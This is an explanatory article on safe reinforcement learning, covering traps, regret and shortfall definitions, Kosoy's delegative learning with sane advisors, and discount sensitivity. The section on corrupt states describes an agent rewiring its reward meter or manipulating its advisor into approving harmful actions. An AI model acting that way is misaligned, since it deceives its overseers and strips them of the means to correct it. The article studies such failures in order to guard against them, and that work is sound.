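# Limiting how much a learning agent loses against a safe baseline policy

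## What is guaranteed, and why learning puts it at risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. At the start the agent knows little or nothing about how the environment works, and it learns mainly by acting. Often a cautious way of behaving already exists that does tolerably well, such as a standard dosing protocol or the habits of an experienced operator. This is the baseline policy. An agent that departs from it may find something better, or may do worse than if it had followed the baseline. A baseline guarantee is a theorem that limits this loss while the agent is still learning.

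Vanessa Kosoy developed much of the theory between 2017 and 2019 as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

### Definitions, with small numbers

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses MDPs with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state, but a learner's policy must also depend on the history, because the history contains the learner's evidence.

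The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a finer definition, the number of steps after which the remaining weight drops below a chosen fraction. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold 63% of the weight, and it takes 299 steps to cover 95%.

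Normalized value rescales the discounted sum so that it lies between 0 and 1. For a policy π that starts in state s,

V^π(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over chance and rₙ is the reward at step n. A reward of 1 forever has value 1. A reward of 1 for 100 steps and 0 afterwards has value 0.63 at γ = 0.99, and losing a single unit of reward right now costs 0.01. The limit of a state's normalized value as γ approaches 1 is its long-run value.

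The shortfall is the value of some reference policy minus the value of the learner, both from the same starting state s₀:

shortfall = V^ref(s₀, γ) − V^learner(s₀, γ).

The shortfall against the optimal policy is called regret. Suppose the optimal policy is worth 0.95, the baseline 0.80 and the learner 0.78. Then the learner's shortfall against the baseline is 0.02 and its regret is 0.17. These values are normalized by dividing by the horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, so the differences equal 2 and 17 units of discounted reward. Each policy is followed separately from the same start, so the learner gets no credit for acting as well as possible in a bad state that the baseline would never have entered.

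### Two environments that no learner can handle together

A trap is a state that permanently lowers the long-run value the agent can reach. Kosoy's example of why traps ruin guarantees has two states and two actions. In environment X, the agent starts in a good state, where it gets a reward of 1 per step. Action a keeps it there. Action b moves it to a second state, where it gets a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does. Environment Y is the same, but with a and b swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

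On the first step, any learner chooses a with some probability q, which is the same in both environments because the learner has not yet observed anything that distinguishes them. In X, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − q. It then collects one reward of 1 and nothing more, so its normalized value is 1 − γ, where the optimum is 1. At γ = 0.99, its regret is at least 0.99 × (1 − q) in X and, by the same reasoning, at least 0.99 × q in Y. These bounds add up to 0.99, so the regret in at least one environment is 0.495 or more. A learner that flips a fair coin and then repeats whatever worked has a regret of exactly 0.495 in both environments, so this is the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve.

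A longer horizon doesn't help either, because the bound is γ/2, which rises towards one half as γ approaches 1. In units of reward, the learner loses 49.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 499.5 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Regret that grows this way is called linear in the horizon. Learning in the usual sense requires sublinear regret, so that normalized regret goes to zero as the horizon grows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the same situation as a choice between Heaven and Hell. The agent can't safely ignore an untried action, because it might lead to Heaven, and can't safely try it, because it might lead to Hell. If a third, harmless action revealed which environment was the real one, a learner could do well in both. Without such a warning, more computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only find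 out by trying the action that could be fatal. Kosoy drew the general lesson in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is that prior knowledge about the environment limits the utility that anyone can guarantee.

### Two ways around the problem, and the accidents they permit

Most of the theory avoids the difficulty in one of two ways. The more direct way is to assume there are no traps. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), for instance, assumes an ergodic MDP, in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues use a weaker condition, recoverability. An agent that follows even the worst policy for a while and then switches to the optimal one must be able to regain most of the value, and the part it can't regain must shrink to zero over time. Under assumptions like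 these, an agent that makes a mistake loses only the time it takes to recover. Ten steps without reward lower normalized value by just under 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and just under 0.01 at γ = 0.999, whereas entering the trap in environment X immediately loses nearly all of the value at both.

The theorems are sound, but their assumption allows algorithms to try everything. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance on each step of picking one of its two actions at random. In environment X, it has a 0.5% chance per step of entering the trap and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Kosoy observes that algorithms with a random exploration phase of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves something similar about agents whose behaviour must converge to optimal across a very broad class of environments.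 Such an agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The other way is to count regret by episodes. This is accurate when the environment really does reset, as a board game or a simulator does. Kosoy objects to relying on resets because a simulation may leave out intricacies of the physical world, which is a serious gap if the task is surgery or controlling a spacecraft. In other work the environment never resets, and episodes exist only in the definition of regret. The regret of each episode is then how much more reward the best policy would have earned than the learner did, *starting from the state in which that episode began*.

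Under this definition, a learner can have low average regret in Environment X while earning almost no reward. If time is divided into episodes of 50 steps and the learner enters the trap on its first move, it loses 49 units of reward in the first episode. Every later episode begins in the trap, where even the best policy earns 0, so the learner's regret there is 0. After 1,000 episodes its average regret is 0.049 per episode and still falling, which looks like successful learning. By then the learner has earned 1 unit of reward in total, whereas the policy "always take a" would have earned 50,000.

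Asymptotic optimality, which requires the learner's value to converge to the best value available from its current situation, has the same flaw. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent satisfies this requirement even if it destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 ever after. The criterion is still useful where traps make bounded regret impossible, because it requires a learner to make the best of its situation. But it measures competence only after the damage is done, and Leike and colleagues, who prove an asymptotic optimality result, warn that it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps.

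### What a baseline or an advisor adds

If the two environments look the same until it's too late, the agent needs information from a source other than its own experiments. One option is to write that information into the program as a formal specification. Kosoy prefers to keep a person involved, because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalize. The advisor, which Plaut and colleagues call a mentor, is the person or program that acts in the agent's place when asked.

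In the example, the learner needs to consult the advisor only once. Suppose it knows that the advisor never walks into traps, and it lets the advisor make the first move. If the advisor takes a, the environment is X, and if the advisor takes b, it is Y. The advisor's move was a good one, so the learner has lost nothing and can then act alone with zero regret. The learner can identify the environment only because it believes the advisor avoids traps. A fixed baseline can give it the same information without an advisor present. If the designers are right that "always take a" is safe here, the environment can't be Y, but if they are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

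The advisor also prevents the opposite failure. A learner that suspects every untried action is a trap may refuse all of them forever, which *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls "Bayesian paranoia". The learner can escape this without taking a risk itself by watching the advisor take an action safely.

An advisor can be useful without being good at the task. In another of Kosoy's posts, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one. A learner that always deferred to such an advisor would be safe but could perform poorly. If two harmless actions give rewards of 1 and 0 and the advisor picks each with equal probability, always deferring has value 0.5 and regret 0.5 at every horizon. So the learner needs a rule for when to act and when to ask. In addition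 to good performance, Plaut and colleagues require the rate of questions to fall to zero over time.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real supervisors. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), the institute's announcement of Kosoy's article, says that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". In the post on the merely sane advisor, Kosoy also criticizes the theory for assuming an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. That is a strong assumption to make about a person, and it excludes the cases where people would most want a machine's help.

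### Three promises that sound alike

"The learner will do about as well as the baseline" can mean several things, and proving one often does not prove another.

The guarantee can be a low *discounted shortfall*, which means that the learner's expected discounted return from the start is at most a small amount c below the baseline's.

A *running guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner is never far behind the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues study one such guarantee, in which the learner's cumulative reward must always stay above a fixed fraction of the baseline's. They show that this can't be guaranteed for the rewards actually received, because even the optimal policy can have a run of bad luck. Their version therefore compares expected rewards, given the policies the learner has selected so far. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning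 under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies a stricter guarantee, in which every episode must be nearly as good as the baseline, so good episodes can't make up for bad ones.

Or it can mean low *regret*, where the standard is the optimal policy and the baseline drops out of the comparison.

Low regret implies low discounted shortfall for any baseline, because no baseline beats the optimum from the same start at the same γ. The converse does not hold, because regret exceeds shortfall by exactly the gap between the baseline and the optimum. With the earlier numbers, a learner that runs the baseline forever has shortfall 0 and always meets the running guarantee, but has regret 0.15.

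A running guarantee on actual rewards would also imply a low discounted shortfall. A discounted sum is a sum of running totals with positive weights, so if the learner's total is never more than 10% behind the baseline's expected total, its discounted value is at most 10% below the baseline's. If the guarantee fails with probability p, that adds at most p to the shortfall, because normalized value can't drop by more than 1. For a baseline worth 0.80 and p = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The guarantee on expected rewards doesn't transfer as directly, because it ignores how earlier rewards influenced which policies the learner chose.

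The shortfall goes to zero only if the p in that sum does too. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability regret bound and still have expected regret that grows linearly, because all the loss occurs in the unlikely case where the bound fails. For example, a 5% chance of an immediate trap lowers expected normalized value by about 0.05, however long the horizon.

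However, neither low discounted shortfall nor low discounted regret implies a running guarantee. For example, a learner in environment X that takes action a for 1,000 steps and b from then on has a regret of about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, measured from the start. After 2,000 steps it has collected half the reward that the baseline "always take a" would have, and it falls further behind on every step. A discounted guarantee protects roughly the first few horizons and almost nothing later, so γ has to be close enough to 1 for the horizon to cover the period people care about.

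The gap can appear even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a learner that chooses between two options, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and picks the bad one on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It errs only ten times in 1,000 steps, and its total regret grows logarithmically. Yet at each of those steps, its value from then on is at least 1 − γ below the best available, and such steps keep occurring forever. Dann and colleagues point out that, in medical terms, regret can be the same for a few severe complications as for many mild side effects. They also show that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret on all two-option problems and a finite cap, holding with high probability, on the number of errors above some small size, because sublinear regret requires it to retry every option infinitely often.

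### The order of work

Building or checking a discounted-shortfall guarantee takes five steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

1. Choose the baseline and check that its actions don't lower long-run value. If they might, the problem of the two environments returns.
2. Measure the discount sensitivity τ, the largest rate at which normalized value changes with γ. Kosoy's estimate is that one non-fatal error costs at most about (1−γ)τ, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.99 and τ = 5.
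3. Bound the loss from switching between policies. The proof cuts time into blocks of T steps and compares the learner with hybrid policies, which copy it up to the start of some block and then hand control to the reference policy. About 1/((1−γ)T) blocks carry significant weight, so the damage that blocks leave behind them adds up to something on the order of τ/T. With τ = 5 and T = 50 that is 0.1.
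4. Decide when the learner may act on its own judgement and when it must ask the advisor, and count the questions.
5. Set the schedule, meaning the length T as a function of γ. Longer blocks reduce the switching loss, but they also hold the learner to a mistaken plan for longer, so T should grow with the horizon and grow more slowly than it.

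## Choosing the baseline and checking that its actions are safe

The later steps depend on telling a recoverable mistake from a permanent one, and Kosoy separates the two by long-run value. Write V⁰(s) for the long-run value of state s under the best possible policy, and Q⁰(s, a) for the long-run value of taking action a once in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action is safe in s if

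Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s),

so that the best achievable future is as good after the action as before it. Every state has at least one safe action, because the first move of an optimal policy loses nothing.

The immediate reward drops out of Q⁰ because its weight, 1 − γ, shrinks to zero. This leaves the average of V⁰ over the states the action may lead to. A detour that loses 1,000 units of reward and then returns the agent to where it started is therefore safe. An action with a 1% chance of a permanent fall from 1 to 0 is unsafe, because its Q⁰ is 0.99. The definition rules out even small risks of permanent loss, so a guarantee for advisors who take such risks requires a different theorem.

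An agent can take only safe actions and still get no reward. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0, and pressing a button that is always within reach starts a permanent reward of 1. Waiting is safe on every step because the button remains within reach, but an agent that waits forever has value 0. Safe actions only keep good outcomes available, so the agent needs some other reason to pursue them.

### Safety relative to a reference policy

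If the aim is only to match the baseline, the best possible future is the wrong yardstick. Kosoy therefore also defines safety relative to an arbitrary reference policy. Let V⁰_ref(s) be the long-run value of following the reference policy from s, and Q⁰_ref(s, a) the long-run value of taking a once and following the reference policy from then on. The action is safe relative to that policy if

Q⁰_ref(s, a) ≥ V⁰_ref(s).

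An inequality replaces the equality because an action can improve on the reference policy, whereas nothing improves on the optimum.

An action can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a machine might earn 0.8 per step under a baseline that always chooses "continue". "Settle" would switch it permanently to a mode that earns 0.85 per step. "Refit" would move it to a workshop, where it would earn 0.3 per step until someone chose "upgrade", and 1 per step forever after that. The baseline never chooses "upgrade", so under the baseline the machine would stay in the workshop.

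| Action | Best long-run value afterwards | Baseline's long-run value afterwards | Safe under the optimal policy? | Safe relative to the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.00 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Settle | 0.85 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Refit | 1.00 | 0.30 | Yes | No |

A learner that only has to match the baseline is allowed to settle, even though settling gives up the chance of earning 1. It is not allowed to refit the machine without approval, because the baseline could not finish the job if it had to take over halfway.

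Safety is defined relative to the baseline because the baseline can take over. If every action the learner takes is safe in this sense, the long-run value that the baseline would earn from the current state never falls in expectation, however long the learner has been in control. Handing control back therefore loses nothing in the long run, and the comparison with hybrid policies relies on this. The guarantee doesn't cover what the learner earns before it hands back control, as the button example shows.

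### What makes an advisor sane

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane, for some ε between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold in every state:

1. The advisor takes only safe actions.
2. With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is optimal at every discount factor above some threshold.

In the relative version, safety is defined relative to the reference policy, and the second condition requires the reference policy's own action. The reference policy must therefore be deterministic, with one action per state.

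Under the first condition, letting the advisor act is harmless in the long run, and the advisor's behaviour is evidence of which actions are safe. If the learner is sure that the advisor might take an action in the current state, it can take that action too, without knowing why the action is safe.

Without the second condition, the learner might never find out that the action it needs is safe. The advisor might avoid a lever because pulling it is fatal or just out of habit, and the learner cannot tell which. If the reference policy pulls the lever and ε is 0.05, a sane advisor pulls it in more than one visit in 20 on average. The chance of 100 visits without a pull is then below 0.6%, so a long run of visits without a pull is strong evidence that the reference policy does not pull the lever. A smaller ε slows this inference, so the learner must ask more times.

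The original version, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, has a slightly weaker second condition, which accepts any action whose loss shrinks at least as fast as (1−γ)². Collecting a single reward of 1 one step late lowers normalized value by (1−γ)², or 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, so an advisor who is a little slow still qualifies. Missing the reward lowers it by 1−γ (0.01 at the same γ), and 1−γ shrinks too slowly to meet the condition. That version also lets the advisor's choices depend on the whole history, whereas Kosoy in 2019 uses an advisor who responds only to the current state. If that advisor is a human operator, the state would have to include fatigue and anything else that changes how the person acts.

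Both versions require sanity in every state that the agent could reach from the start. The result doesn't seem to be limited to ergodic environments. In environment X, the agent can reach the trap from the start, so the trap stays in the model, but the agent can't return from it, so the environment isn't ergodic. Michael Cohen seems to misread this point in a comment under *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, where he objects that the proof discards unreachable states and suspects that the result therefore covers only ergodic environments.

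A sane advisor can still be a poor one, like the advisor who picked at random between two harmless actions. Kosoy gives the example of a multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and no choice affects what it can do later. Every action in a bandit is safe, so an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of options. If the options differ in average reward, a learner that always defers to this advisor has regret that never shrinks.

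### Why using only the baseline's actions is not enough

These definitions are needed because the simpler rule of letting the learner do only what the baseline might do fails when the baseline makes an irreversible choice at random.

Suppose the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 0.5, then must choose between two doors. The first leads to a reward of 0.4 per step forever, and the second to 0.6. The baseline flips a fair coin, so its normalized value is 0.5 at every γ. A learner that always takes the first door does only what the baseline might do, yet it loses 0.1 per step forever relative to the baseline's average. Its normalized value is 0.1γ lower, which amounts to 9.9 units of total discounted reward at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 units at γ = 0.999. The loss in total reward grows linearly with the horizon, just as if the learner had fallen into a trap.

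Under the relative definition, taking the first door is unsafe relative to the baseline, because the door leads to a long-run value of 0.4 and the baseline's is 0.5. The baseline takes that door half the time, so it is not sane relative to itself. The same is true of any randomized baseline whose possible actions differ in long-run value, because its value is the average over those actions and at least one of them must be below that average. The random advisor in the bandit avoids this problem because its choices aren't permanent.

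One remedy is for the learner to hand control to the baseline at the doors. The baseline then flips the coin, so the learner's expected value is 0.5 and the shortfall is zero. Another remedy is to weaken the guarantee by comparing the learner with the policy "always take the first door", which is worth about 0.4. Both doors are safe relative to that policy, and the baseline is a sane advisor because it takes the first door with probability 0.5. However, the guarantee then protects only the baseline's worst permanent outcome. To protect the average of 0.5, the designers need a deterministic baseline or a rule about how often the learner may take each door.

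A deterministic baseline is always sane relative to itself, however bad it is, because the only action it takes is the reference policy's. In environment X, the policy "always take b" enters the trap on its first step but still passes the test. A theorem could then guarantee that the learner will do about as well as an agent that earns nothing. Relative safety shows only whether the learner can match the baseline, so the designers must judge separately whether the baseline is good enough.

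A common rule about frequencies limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the learner's action probabilities depart from those of a trusted policy. This allows more nuance than a list of permitted actions, but the problem with the doors remains. Always taking the first door instead of flipping a coin has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, which the learner incurs only once, while the loss continues on every later step. Over a long run, a limit on the average divergence per step would barely restrict this choice.

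The trusted policy may also be a learned imitation, in which case the learner doesn't know the true probabilities. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* examines this case, which matters because developers train leading language models with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. It shows that when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do, the KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. So a learned model of a person or program might not be a sane advisor, even if the original is.

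### When rewards or advice can no longer be trusted

The discussion so far assumes that the reward signal is correct and the advisor behaves reliably in every state. A corrupt state is one where either assumption fails. Someone may have tampered with the instrument that reports the reward, for example, or manipulated the advisor into approving harmful actions. The learner can't detect corruption from its reward alone, because the reward may still be excellent.

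*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* handles the problem by dividing the states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and as long as it remains in one, the advisor must satisfy both parts of sanity. There are three further conditions:

- No action that the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state, even with small probability.
- In every uncorrupt state, some action keeps the agent among the uncorrupt states with certainty and is almost exactly optimal, with a loss that shrinks like (1−γ)³.
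- If two hypotheses both class the current situation as uncorrupt, they must agree about the reward there.

The condition about staying uncorrupt ensures that the agent loses almost nothing by avoiding corrupt states. If the only route to a very good outcome ran through a corrupt state, a learner that avoided corruption could not compete with the optimal policy. The proof replaces all the corrupt states with one inescapable state that gives reward 0, so that the learner treats corruption as a trap, and then applies the ordinary argument.

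For example, a robot might earn 0.7 per step for honest work but be able to rewire its reward meter to show 1 forever. Under hypothesis A the rewired meter shows a genuine reward, and under hypothesis B rewiring leads to a corrupt state. Both hypotheses predict the same readings, so the robot couldn't find out which is true by rewiring the meter. But if A were true, rewiring would be optimal, and a sane advisor would do it with probability above ε on each visit. If ε is 0.05 and the advisor does honest work 100 times in a row, the odds on A relative to B fall by a factor of more than 160, so the robot rejects A without touching the meter.

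The argument depends on the assumption about the advisor, and real corruption comes in degrees. A supervisor who has heard a slanted summary may be only partly compromised, and people don't always manage to avoid such influences. Kosoy has conceded that simply dividing states into corrupt and uncorrupt leaves this out, and suggests that a better model would limit how far the learner's behaviour can drift from the advisor's.

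An advisor with good intentions may still not be sane, because the definition depends on what actions do, not on what the advisor expects them to do. For example, a careful engineer who approves a device without understanding that it can copy itself may be acting unsafely. Kosoy proposes that the advisor carry out a complicated plan only after writing down the reasoning, and that the learner justify its own plans in the same way. Kosoy considers this insufficient on its own, since a learner could record every argument for a plan and leave out those against it.

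### The Hippocratic principle

The comparisons above use the true environment, which the user doesn't know. Kosoy has proposed a different standard, the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse than if the user handled them alone, *in expectation according to the user's beliefs*. The argument for it is that someone who has such a system can either run it or keep looking for a better design, and the principle implies that running it looks at least as good to that person.

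The formal version considers an event at which the experiment ends, and compares the state that the AI has reached by then with the state the user would have reached. The user's own valuation decides how good each state is. For each possible world w, let U(w) be the expected valuation if the user acts alone and A(w) the expected valuation if the AI acts. The requirement is

average over w of max(0, U(w) − A(w)) ≤ c,

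where the average follows the AI's prior probabilities and c is a small tolerance. The condition must hold for every choice of stopping event, provided that the event is certain to happen eventually. The AI thus can't make things worse now on the promise of a later recovery.

Taking the maximum with zero means that gains in one world can't offset losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the AI does 0.3 better than the user in the first and 0.2 worse in the second. On average it does 0.05 better, but the left-hand side is 0.1, so the AI fails the test at any tolerance below 0.1.

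Comparing plans by the user's valuation can give the opposite result to comparing them by what really happens. Suppose a user would choose plan A, which is worth 0.5 and which the user values correctly. Plan B is worth 0.1, but the user thinks it is worth 0.7. Plan C is worth 0.9, but the user thinks it is worth 0.3. If the experiment ends before the user learns more, an AI that chooses B satisfies the Hippocratic principle despite a true shortfall of 0.4 relative to A. An AI that chooses C violates the principle by 0.2, although it serves the user far better.

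Still, a guarantee about the true environment depends on assumptions that the user can't be sure of. Suppose a theorem limits the shortfall to 0.02 in every environment that meets its conditions, and the user is 95% confident that the real one does. If the largest possible shortfall is 1, the user's expected shortfall is at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. Most of that comes from doubt about the assumptions, so a theorem with a tighter limit would help this user less than a better reason to trust the advisor.

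An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always deferring to the user. To show that it could do better, Kosoy sketched a protocol in which the user regularly reports the chances of success and failure over time if left to work alone. The AI then performs a short manoeuvre by *quantilization*, which means sampling from the top fraction of things the user might do, ranked here by how optimistic the user would be at the end. If the user has a 0.1% chance of being corrupted in that period and the AI samples from the top 10%, the AI's chance of causing corruption is at most 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%. It then returns to the user's policy, and can repeat the process if the new report is also good. The risk adds up, so ten manoeuvres could carry a total risk of nearly 10%.

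Kosoy later noted that this first version was not entirely right and pointed to an improved one. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* raises a problem that is harder to fix, which is that the scheme needs people to give well-calibrated estimates. If a user reports a 0.1% risk when the real risk is 2%, the 1% limit would become 20%.

The principle is stricter than relative safety in one respect, if the user values future opportunities. The machine that settles for 0.85 does better than the baseline's 0.8, but it destroys the chance of an upgrade. Kosoy's earlier dangerousness bound accounts for this by comparing two cases, one that follows the baseline until some event occurs and one that follows the learner until then. After the event, both switch to the policy the user judges best. If the user knows about the upgrade, the long-run value is 1 after following the baseline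 and 0.85 after following the learner, so settling loses 0.15.

### What can be checked, and how a false assumption would show

Designers can start by checking, for each irreversible choice, whether the baseline always chooses the same way and, if not, whether the outcomes differ in the long run. If records show that operators in the same situation have made different choices, with lasting differences in results, then the baseline has the problem of the two doors.

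Records can also be used to check how often the advisor takes the reference action. If ε is 0.05, the probability that the action is missing from 60 independent visits to a state is below 5%. But this check requires many visits to the same state, and states that arise only in rare emergencies may have too few.

Establishing from data that the advisor takes *only* safe actions is much harder. After 10,000 independent steps without a disaster, the usual 95% confidence level still allows a risk of 0.03% per step, which amounts to a 26% chance of disaster over 1,000 steps. Some permanent damage also takes a long time to appear. The case for safety therefore has to rest mainly on knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical limit that prevents an overdose, with the record as supporting evidence.

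The learner also needs suitable hypotheses. Kosoy assumes a finite list in which each entry describes both an environment and an advisor, and the theorem covers only those entries. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* expresses doubt that designers of more advanced systems can start by proving a guarantee of this kind. If an algorithm plans and reasons about how to improve its own model of the world, they may have to rule out some strange failures directly before they can prove any regret bound.

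Some false assumptions can be detected. The clearest sign is that the advisor does something that is impossible under every remaining hypothesis. When this happens, the delegation rule in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* resets the learner's beliefs to equal weights. This can happen even when the assumptions are true, because the learner drops unlikely hypotheses and may have dropped the true one. But with ten hypotheses and a cutoff of 0.001, the probability of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 0.9%, averaged over which hypothesis is true. In a real system, it would be wiser to stop and investigate than to reset and carry on.

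Other false assumptions produce no warning. If the advisor takes a risky action and happens to survive, the learner counts the action as safe and may repeat it many times. In a corrupt state, the learner sees the same high rewards and advisor approval that it would see if nothing were wrong. To detect the corruption, designers need a measurement that the learner can't influence, or a second advisor who hasn't been exposed to the same influence as the first.

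## Measuring how much value depends on the discount factor

An action can leave long-run value intact and still be expensive at the discount factor the agent really uses. The detour in the previous section that lost 1,000 units of reward is safe, but if it earns nothing for 1,000 steps, it wipes out almost the whole value at γ = 0.99. A guarantee therefore needs a measure of how far a state's value at γ can lie from its long-run value. That measure is the discount sensitivity τ:

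τ = the largest |dV(s, θ)/dθ| over all states s and all discount factors θ between γ and 1.

V is the value under the reference policy. Kosoy's main theorem compares the learner with the optimal policy, so V is the best achievable value in that theorem. For a guarantee against a baseline, V is the baseline's value.

### The price of a recoverable mistake

By the mean value theorem, a smooth function changes over an interval by at most its steepest slope times the interval's length. The interval from γ to 1 has length 1 − γ, so in every state

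|V(s, γ) − V⁰(s)| ≤ τ(1 − γ).

Suppose the learner takes a safe action instead of the reference policy's action, then follows the reference policy. The reference action leads to states whose long-run value averages V⁰(s), so their average value at γ is at most V⁰(s) + τ(1−γ). Because the learner's action is safe, it leads to states whose long-run value averages at least V⁰(s), so their average value at γ is at least V⁰(s) − τ(1−γ). The learner therefore loses at most 2τ(1−γ) by deviating. Kosoy's rougher estimate, (1−γ)τ, omits the factor of 2 and is accurate when one of the two average values at γ already equals its long-run value.

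Dividing by 1 − γ converts this to units of reward and gives 2τ, which does not grow with the horizon. With τ = 5, one safe mistake loses at most 10 units of reward, out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. With a long horizon, a recoverable mistake therefore loses only a small fraction of the total reward. The bound does not cover unsafe actions, which lower V⁰ itself.

### A bad state and the time it takes to leave it

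Take an environment with two states. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. The reference policy stays in the good state forever, and from the bad state it escapes to the good one with probability p on each step. The good state has value 1 at every γ. The bad state gives nothing now, and on the next step the agent is in the good state with probability p and still in the bad one otherwise, so

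V(bad) = γ[p + (1 − p)V(bad)], which gives V(bad) = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The derivative of V(bad) with respect to γ is p/(1 − γ(1−p))². It grows with γ and reaches 1/p at γ = 1, so τ = 1/p. This is also the average number of steps the agent spends in the bad state. For p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, V(bad) is about 0.908. Falling into the bad state therefore lowers the agent's value by about 0.092, slightly less than τ(1−γ) = 0.1.

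| Escape probability p | τ | V(bad) at γ = 0.99 | V(bad) at γ = 0.999 | V(bad) at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.497 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As p shrinks toward 0, τ grows without limit, but at p = 0 it drops to zero because a bad state with no escape is worth 0 at every discount factor. The long-run value of the bad state also drops from 1 to 0, so any action that leads there is unsafe. A learner that looked only at τ would conclude that this environment is harmless, so only the safe-action condition protects the agent.

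The definition of safety thus makes a sharp distinction where the actual losses change smoothly. An action that leads to the bad state is safe at p = 0.001 and unsafe at p = 0, yet at γ = 0.99 the value of that state only falls from 0.09 to 0. A fault that takes 1,000 steps to repair is nearly as bad as a permanent one for an agent with a horizon of 100 steps, but a modest setback for an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps. Whether a slow recovery counts as a trap therefore depends on τ(1−γ), the recovery time divided by the horizon. If this ratio is near or above 1, the bound is uninformative, since no loss of normalized value can exceed 1.

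In that case, designers could model the slow state as one with no escape. The state would no longer contribute to τ, and the theorem would require an advisor who never enters it. This requirement is stricter, but the guarantee would not be vacuous.

### What τ has to do with bias

Researchers who study long-run average reward use an older quantity for the same purpose. The bias of a state is the total reward an agent starting there gains or loses, relative to its long-run average, before its behaviour settles. In the example, an agent that starts in the bad state misses 1/p units of reward on average before it escapes, so the bad state has bias −1/p and the good state has bias 0. The bias span, the largest difference in bias between two states, is 1/p.

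Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the optimal bias as the limit, as γ approaches 1, of the unnormalized value minus the long-run average reward divided by 1 − γ, and cite Puterman's 1994 textbook for the fact that this limit exists. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the definition into an expansion of normalized value:

V(s, γ) = V⁰(s) + (1 − γ)·h(s) + smaller terms,

where h(s) is the bias of s. The derivative at γ = 1 is therefore −h(s). A state with a large negative bias is one whose value rises steeply as the agent becomes more patient.

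The expansion is accurate only for discount factors very close to 1. Further from 1, the smaller terms can matter. Suppose a policy earns 0 for 100 steps, then 1 for 100 steps, then 0.5 forever. Relative to its long-run average of 0.5, it loses 50 units and then gains them back, so the starting state has bias 0. But its value at γ = 0.99 is only 0.30, because the earlier loss is discounted less than the later gain.

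For a fixed policy, an exact formula replaces the smaller terms. The bias satisfies a bookkeeping rule, which is that h(s) equals the current reward minus V⁰(s), plus the average bias of the next state. Substituting this into the discounted sum and cancelling gives

V(s, γ) = V⁰(s) + (1 − γ)·[h(s) − h̄(s, γ)],

where h̄ is the average bias of the states the policy visits from the next step on, with weights that shrink by a factor γ per step. In the example with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, h is −10 and h̄ is −0.83, which gives 1 − 0.01 × 9.17 = 0.908 again.

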